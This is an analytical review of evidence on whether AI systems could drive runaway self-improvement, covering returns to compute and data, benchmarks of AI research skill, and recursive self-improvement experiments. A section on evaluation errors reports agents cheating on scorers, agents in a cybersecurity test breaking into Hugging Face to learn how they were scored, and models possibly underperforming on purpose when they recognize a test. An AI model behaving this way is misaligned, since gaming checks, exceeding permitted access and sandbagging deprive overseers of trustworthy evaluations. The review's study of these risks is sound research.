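The changes that were expected to need scale improved with model size but never beat the baseline, so the test does not show that they help in large models. The changes that were expected to work at any size lost about half their combined gain when the model doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would help little in frontier models, but two sizes this close together are too few to show whether it would.

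Josephson guesses that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Multiplying the team's own estimates together and counting the result in doublings gives a share nearer 87%. He also says that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The study instead classifies advances by the scale at which their benefits appear, and leaves open the possibility that researchers may discover them in small experiments. For example, the smaller version of the original transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations to train, which a single modern AI chip can do in a few hours.

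*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. That half may account for much less than half of the combined gain, however, if the most valuable innovations also took the most compute to develop.

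In his earlier Forethought paper, Davidson argued that algorithms kept improving even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, enough to reveal which ideas will work at scale. This explains why big companies have an advantage, but it is a weaker argument against a software explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep running experiments of that size.

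### Gains that came from bigger training runs

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement may grow only as training runs grow, even when researchers can find the improvement with little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with published estimates for changes they did not test, the total gain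 was less than 100 times.

Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The compute gap between a modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 did not widen in this way.

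Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and got a 3,360-fold total gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. A factor of 3.7 came from a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of data, and a factor of 2.6 came from everything else. The first two account for 88% of the doublings. In training runs about a million times smaller, the total gain would be about 20-fold. Companies may therefore have achieved most of the measured progress by applying two ideas to ever larger training runs.

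The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

Estimates of r attribute all growth in software efficiency to researchers. If larger training runs produced part of that growth, that part would stop when the stock of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts this point in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He writes that if algorithms would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, which could very plausibly block an explosion.

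The evidence for such a large correction is thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, and the training runs of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger. The two innovations keep their majority share even if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the difference. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks), which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

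In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho weighs this correction against another. His best guess is that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year rather than threefold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A tenfold rate corresponds to an r of 2.0, and halving that to allow for scale dependence gives 1.0, close to his and Whitfill's original figure. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

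### How much of the progress is data

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the modest differences in their design can explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the rest comes from better training data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, add text written by other models and pay experts for examples. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

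Some of these savings come partly from how compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does not by itself produce a model more capable than the teacher.

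Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and algorithms separately. They trained models from scratch using combinations of seven public recipes for building a model and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

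Together, the newest data and recipe gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the whole period. That is a third of the product of the two separate factors, and well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, partly because the models were tiny, each trained with no more than 10^19 operations. Small models have little spare capacity and benefit more from careful filtering, while many changes to model design were meant to make much larger runs possible. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 may therefore not hold at the frontier.

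If most progress comes from data, a self-improvement loop inside a data center may be weaker than the historical record suggests. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can only help so much. However, Ryan Greenblatt points out that much of the work on data is training on different data and seeing what helps, which automated researchers could do well.

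Davidson expects data to slow an explosion without stopping it. Developers now get high-quality data from human experts and from software that people have written. Above the human level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking longer about each one. He argues that this makes every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would otherwise take less time than the last, it still will. That holds only if the added difficulty stays constant. If good examples took more resources to make with each generation, r would fall.

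### Experiments that would narrow the range

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment to replace inference from incomplete records. Researchers have since run small versions of some of them. The cost estimates below assume a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

**Random compute budgets.** Ho and Whitfill propose varying only the computing power given to randomly chosen researchers. With their compute share of two thirds, a team with a tenth of the usual budget should progress at about a fifth of the usual speed. If such teams kept half their speed, the implied compute share would be 0.3, and r with fixed chips would rise from 0.32 to about 0.78. If software efficiency were also assumed to grow tenfold a year, r would be about 1.6, above the threshold. If the teams kept only an eighth of their speed, r would fall to about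 0.09 on the original assumptions. Teams would have to avoid sharing results during the trial, since those with small budgets would otherwise benefit from experiments run on other teams' compute.

Only AI companies could do this near the frontier, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it expensive. They suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, gives each run a fixed budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty runs at each of 4, 40 and 400 chip-hours would cost about $22,000 in chip time, plus fees for the AI models. A university could afford that, but the results might not hold for experiments thousands of times larger.

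Existing data on agents cannot replace random assignment. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs by AI coding agents and found that runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 among runs with the same agent and model. But this may be because agents carry on for longer when their search is going well. METR (2026) measured returns to spending, using a public contest to train the small model NanoGPT faster. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated that people become the cheaper option at a budget between zero and $3,000. Neither study varied labor and compute separately, so neither shows how well one can replace the other.

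**Separating data from algorithms.** Patel and Han have measured the separate contributions of data and algorithms at small scale. The 49 training runs in their main comparison took little more than 100 chip-hours and cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the additional runs needed for tuning. Testing two training recipes on each of two datasets would take four runs. At 10^23 operations each, ten thousand times Patel and Han's largest scale, these would cost about $700,000, which a well-funded nonprofit could pay. Finding that algorithms contribute a larger share of the gains would raise the estimated risk of recursive self-improvement. A larger share for data would lower it only if the data had to come from people, so a better experiment would also compare data made by AI systems with data made by human experts. If models trained on the AI-made data did as well or better, dependence on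 data would be much less of an obstacle to self-improvement.

**Transfer across scales.** Researchers would test many improvements in small training runs, then repeat the tests in larger ones. If the small runs correctly identified the best ideas and the gains held up, companies could do most of their research cheaply, and a software explosion would be more likely. An explosion would be less likely if gains shrank with size or if the best ideas looked useless in small runs. Gundlach et al. and Sanderson et al. did this with small models. Testing 20 improvements at 10^23 operations each would cost about $3.5 million in total. At 10^25, still below today's largest runs, each test would cost about $17 million, and only a few companies or governments could pay for a series of them.

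AI companies may already have much of the data needed to tell how well small-scale results predict large-scale ones. One researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A company could publish how often this happens, and how closely gains at the two scales match, without describing the ideas.

### Studying the barriers instead

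One critic of Ho and Whitfill's proposal would rather study what keeps AI systems from doing the research at all. Models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, apply it less reliably in new situations and do not keep learning as they work. If these weaknesses persist, AI labor will not be good enough, so how well labor could replace chips will hardly matter.

Davidson replies that AI researchers can work on data efficiency itself. The loop needs AI systems that are good at AI research, where data are plentiful, and those systems could then look for a learning method that needs fewer examples. He argues that such a method should also work outside the data center, because learning methods carry over between subjects much better than trained models do. For example, the method that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Human researchers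 are already making some progress. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train with limited text and unlimited computing power, and found that the best setting for one standard safeguard against memorizing the data was 30 times stronger than usual.

This reply assumes that AI systems are already good enough researchers to find the better method, which the critic doubts. Davidson himself acknowledges that AI systems might match people at working with existing methods but fall behind on methods they invent. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, and a newly invented technique would have none of these. He expects this problem to slow the loop rather than stop it.

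Researchers could test this by giving AI systems and human experts a short description of a technique newer than the systems' training data and asking both to improve it. If the systems did much worse than they do with familiar techniques while the experts did not, a forecaster should expect the self-improvement loop to struggle once it moved beyond what people had already written about. If the systems did as well with the new technique as with familiar ones, the results on compute budgets and transfer across scales would matter more.

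## Tests of research skill, from scored tasks to open-ended problems

Whether a self-improvement loop can start depends on how good AI systems are at research. Some evaluators give a model a task that a computer can score, such as making a small language model train faster. Others give it an open question and ask experts to judge the answer. In 2026 the best models overtook human experts on several computer-scored tests but did poorly on most of the open-ended ones.

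### How METR measures the time horizon

The early tests of AI research used automatic scoring. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, MLE-bench has 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published AI papers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's tests, agents often beat people on small, low-budget jobs but fell behind as the jobs got harder and the budgets larger. An average score hides this pattern. METR has since added the RE-Bench problems to a larger collection of tasks and now rates models by the length of job they can manage.

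The result is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

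chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent can consistently succeed on some and consistently fail on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

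*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

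The last of those figures is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate the model's limit, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR extended its tests in November. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

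### What horizon would amount to automated research

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasters who extrapolate from it must decide what horizon would be enough to automate research. Suppose a good research paper takes one person three months, or about 500 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon is five doublings short of that. Horizons would reach that length in 20 months if they doubled every four months, and in almost three years if they doubled every seven.

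This calculation treats every doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without that assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how the steps between 16 and 500 hours compare, because so few tasks are that long. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has even steps, so a straight line on a chart cannot show whether ability is growing steadily.

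METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the project. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the gap between test results and real work could be large. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, whereas METR's tests had shown horizons of 12 hours or more since February.

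In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap between the charts and practice may arise because METR times newcomers, while a company would naturally think of its own staff, who know the code and might need three hours for a job that takes a newcomer ten. But this difference in timing should produce a constant gap, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

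A long horizon may not be necessary. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. If a company can divide its research into short pieces like these, agents with a modest horizon could do most of it. That would not work if each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in debugging a complicated system. Forecasters disagree about the required horizon partly because they disagree about how much research can be divided this way.

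### Choosing experiments efficiently

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built *TasteVal* to test research taste separately from coding skill. It does not test the choice of which problem to study. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment. It has 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

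The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and protecting them from hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another that they did not use. In it, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text in all nine as well as possible.

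The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After 4 to 16 hours of paid preparation, they used the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The benchmark compares models with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

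Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly between them. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six runs against the best of about three people. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 5 months. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold if extra chip time brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of chip time adds the same small amount to the score, a model that becomes twice as efficient reaches the old score in half the time but ends only that small amount higher. If the multiplier's trend also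 holds in far larger experiments, it would still be like giving a company with a fixed stock of chips more chips for its experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, and a few changed a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the test cannot show whether models are worse than people at inventing new methods.

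The runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed exposed a weakness in how models interpret results. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. Models are getting better at predicting results, which would let a company skip some experiments. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

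With the three-month doubling as an input, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts the chance that improving research taste alone would produce a runaway loop at 88%, up from 51%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point adds about 9% to research effort, short of the 15% the loop needs, but they left research taste out. On *TasteVal*, efficiency has recently risen by about 15% per ECI point. Adding this effect would take the loop past the threshold under most of their assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, but in far fewer cases if people still received a third of the money. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that skill at choosing small, quickly scored experiments grows at the same rate as skill at choosing large, slow ones.

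### Open questions judged by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent had six days to answer each question and write its own paper, with $3,000 of credit for running AI models and additional money for chips. One of the researchers behind each original paper reviewed the result. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

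One question was whether a language model's personality can be separated into traits and controlled by altering the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become inaccurate on new data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewers gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas were similar to those of the original authors, but they discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it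 had looked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Neither started again, although each finished with more than half of its credit unspent. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours studying the logs to identify these failures. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. It made most of the same mistakes, but it did use up its $3,000, in just over two days.

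Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher with only six days might have been rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgment, not to the amount of work, and that the agents did not use the resources they had.

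Before the experiment, twelve of the coauthors predicted the outcome. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections should have changed their views only a little. The engineering surprised them more, because nine of the eleven who answered that question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

METR's November tests produced similar results with newer models. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

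Anthropic tested judgment alone with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers decided which one in each pair was better. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Anthropic estimates that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

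TASTE is weaker evidence for forecasters than these scores suggest. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best model may have been guessing. The experts' judgments were also unstable. Outside researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, before the experts discussed their disagreements and dropped the pairs they felt unsure about. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with the experts, and a model with better judgment would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

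### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different models. The agents in the main shadow evaluations ran on Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of only 0.84 on *TasteVal*, below the best human experts. Opus 5.5 is 2.7 times as efficient, a gain that takes four or five months at the current pace of progress. Newer models might do better in a shadow evaluation. But newer models still did badly in METR's tests and the rerun of TASTE, so the age of the models cannot be the whole explanation.

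Open-ended research also lacks a score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models built their own tests instead, and Opus 5.0 built better ones than Opus 4.5. Losing half its efficiency is a much smaller failure than writing a paper that experts reject outright, so a missing score does not fully explain the shadow evaluation results either.

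Even with the score hidden, the models knew what problem they had to solve. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to abandon an approach. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates the strategic skill of choosing a problem from the tactical skill of designing and interpreting experiments. Current models seem strong at the tactical skill but weak at the strategic one.

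One would expect this from reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

How much this weakness limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI research can be scored. Filtering training data and speeding up training runs can be, and they account for a good deal of past progress. A design as new as the transformer is harder to reach through small, measured improvements. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If a company automated everything except strategic decisions, the time people took to make those decisions would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's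 law).

A larger shadow evaluation could show which explanation is right. It would draw one question from each of twenty unpublished papers. A human researcher new to the question and an agent running a current model would each get six days and the same computing budget, and reviewers would not know which papers were by agents. The agents' credit would cost $60,000. The researchers would cost about $114,000 for eight-hour days at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for experts, not counting computing or reviewers' time. If the agents' papers did as well as the human ones, forecasters would lose their best evidence that open-ended research is still beyond AI. If the agents again dropped good ideas after a few hours and the human researchers did not, the rapid gains on scored tests would be a poor guide to when companies could do without human researchers.

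### What the mathematical proofs add

In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

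These results avoid several weaknesses of the other tests. A computer can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust a reviewer's opinion. The problems had no published solutions for a model to memorize. Mathematicians had also chosen them long before, so no one could suspect a company of picking easy ones. The LessWrong analysis found little support for the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

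The proofs favor the explanation that the agents failed in the shadow evaluations because they could not tell which of their ideas were good without something to check them against. Some of the coauthors instead blame a lack of creativity, but a wave of solutions to famous problems would be very unlikely if models could not produce original ideas at all. It would be much less surprising if models could produce good ideas but needed a check to identify them. If this explanation is right, AI companies could make progress by building better automatic checks for research.

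The proofs are weaker evidence that AI can run a research program, because people had already chosen the problems and knew exactly what would count as a solution. A mathematician can also test an argument without building anything, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks of chip time. A company that ran ten thousand agents for 88 hours could not give each one its own large training run.

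### Errors that raise or lower the scores

**Weak prompting and tools** make a model look less capable than it is. In the shadow evaluations, a software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, each time erasing part of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the two runs failed in the same ways. On *TasteVal*, software that made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the difference could be due to chance. An expert's attempt cost about 30 times as much as one by Opus 5.5, so evaluators could also spend far more on each run.

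Companies' own safeguards can have a similar effect. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of those models' scores instead of counting it as a failure. A company that uses a model without such limits may get more research out of it than any outside test can show.

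**Leaked answers** have the opposite effect, because a model that has seen the solution during training does not need to work it out. Keeping tasks secret prevents this, but also stops other researchers from checking whether the tasks are fair. Unpublished papers are a good source of questions only until they are published. One of the two papers in the shadow evaluation became public soon after the experiment, so evaluators can't safely use its question for models trained after that.

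**Cheating** also raises scores. An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program or train on data the rules forbid. METR uses AI systems and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run, confirmed its findings by hand and found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models. They attribute this partly to careful prompts and task design. In July 2026, by contrast, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

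An agent that follows the rules can still appear to make progress by luck. If it tries hundreds of changes and keeps the one with the best score, it will sometimes keep a change that did nothing. The Decoder reports that METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the NanoGPT contest and found that they were random variation. Evaluators can catch this by repeating the winning run several times.

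**A model's ability to recognize a test** is the hardest of these problems to correct. A model might deliberately do badly if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it would at work, though this finding does not show that the model held anything back. Kirgis and colleagues think it is becoming impossible to hide an evaluation from a capable model, which is partly why they told their agents about theirs.

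A high score on a well-guarded test shows that a model has at least that much ability, because it cannot fake a correct proof or a faster training run. A low score may have several causes, including that the model is hiding an ability. Evaluators can narrow down the causes by briefly training the model on similar tasks with a reward for success. If its score jumps after too few examples to teach it the skill, it probably already had the ability.

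## Experiments in which AI systems build or improve other AI systems

A high score on a research test shows what a model can do now, but not whether the improvements it makes would help it or its successor make further ones. Researchers have begun to study this directly by having an AI system improve an AI system, and some repeat the process for several rounds.

### One-off gains and compounding gains

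An AI agent that rewrites a customer-service chatbot's software makes a one-off improvement, because the agent itself gets no better at rewriting software. Gains compound only if the improved system is also better at making improvements, as in Yampolskiy's strong RSI. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a slightly weaker criterion for recursion, requiring only that a change the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. An agent that rewrites its improvement routine meets this criterion even if the new routine is no better, but collecting useful notes under a fixed routine is not enough.

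A simple measure of compounding is the gain in one round divided by the gain in the round before. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and this ratio stays at 0.6, the next three rounds add 6, 3.6 and 2.16 points. The total gain approaches 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 points, with about 23 of them coming in the first five rounds. If the ratio stays at 1.2, the first three gains are 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and the total passes 250 after ten rounds and grows without limit.

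*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a related criterion, a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small increase in AI capability could raise the productivity of research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the same increase makes further progress. Suppose an increase in capability could make research 30% more productive, two thirds of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 25% harder. R is then 0.8, and the effect of the improvement fades from one generation to the next. If the company removed the delays and errors that waste the other third, R would be 1.2 without any change in the model's ability.

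The two criteria agree when staff, chips, budgets and the length of a round all stay constant. Gains then grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1, so R = 1 marks the same balance as r = 1 in growth models. Growing budgets can raise the gains even when R is below 1, so rising gains count as compounding only if the experiment holds outside inputs fixed.

R can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's, the pair has an R of 1.1. A loop that fades inside one company is therefore weaker evidence about the whole field than about that company.

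### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its rewrites instead. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, and the agent edits its own code. If the new version works, it joins the archive, where later versions can build on it. Because the archive keeps many versions, a change can turn out to be useful several generations later.

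The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The run cost about $22,000. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the tools, instructions and procedures around it. People chose the model, the coding problems and the rules for picking which agent to build on.

The rise to 50% shows that the agent got better at coding. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains that it is harder to establish whether the agent also got better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues compared a run in which the agent doing the rewriting could change with one in which it stayed fixed. This shows whether letting it change helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon have different agents to work on, so one may do better because it has reached a version that is easier to improve.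 The cleaner design is a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what they produce.

Few researchers have run a swap test, which compares the original and updated improvers on the same system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only four include a swap test with equal budgets. MetaRSI gave a clear positive result, with the updated improver adding 7.2 points to a system and the original adding 4.9. STOP gave a mixed result, since the updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. An AI system can therefore get better at making improvements, at least once and under some conditions.

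### Loops that ran for several rounds

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop named AIDE² for eight days. One agent proposed changes to the code of another, a research agent that trains models, designs algorithms and improves the software around language models. Each new version attempted the same tasks on the same budget, and the loop kept it only if it beat the current best version on data that the research agent could not see. The loop kept seven of the 99 proposed rewrites, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749.

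People chose the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting a rewrite and both language models. Weco's hand-built agent did all the rewriting during the eight days. The improved agent never took over that job, so the run's gains could not have fully compounded.

Luck can produce a series of accepted changes like this one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop judging 99 useless proposals by noisy scores would still accept about four of them on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four. Four tests that played no part in choosing the rewrites give better evidence:

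| Unseen test | Starting agent | Best agent by step 47 | Best agent by step 85 | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Kaggle competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

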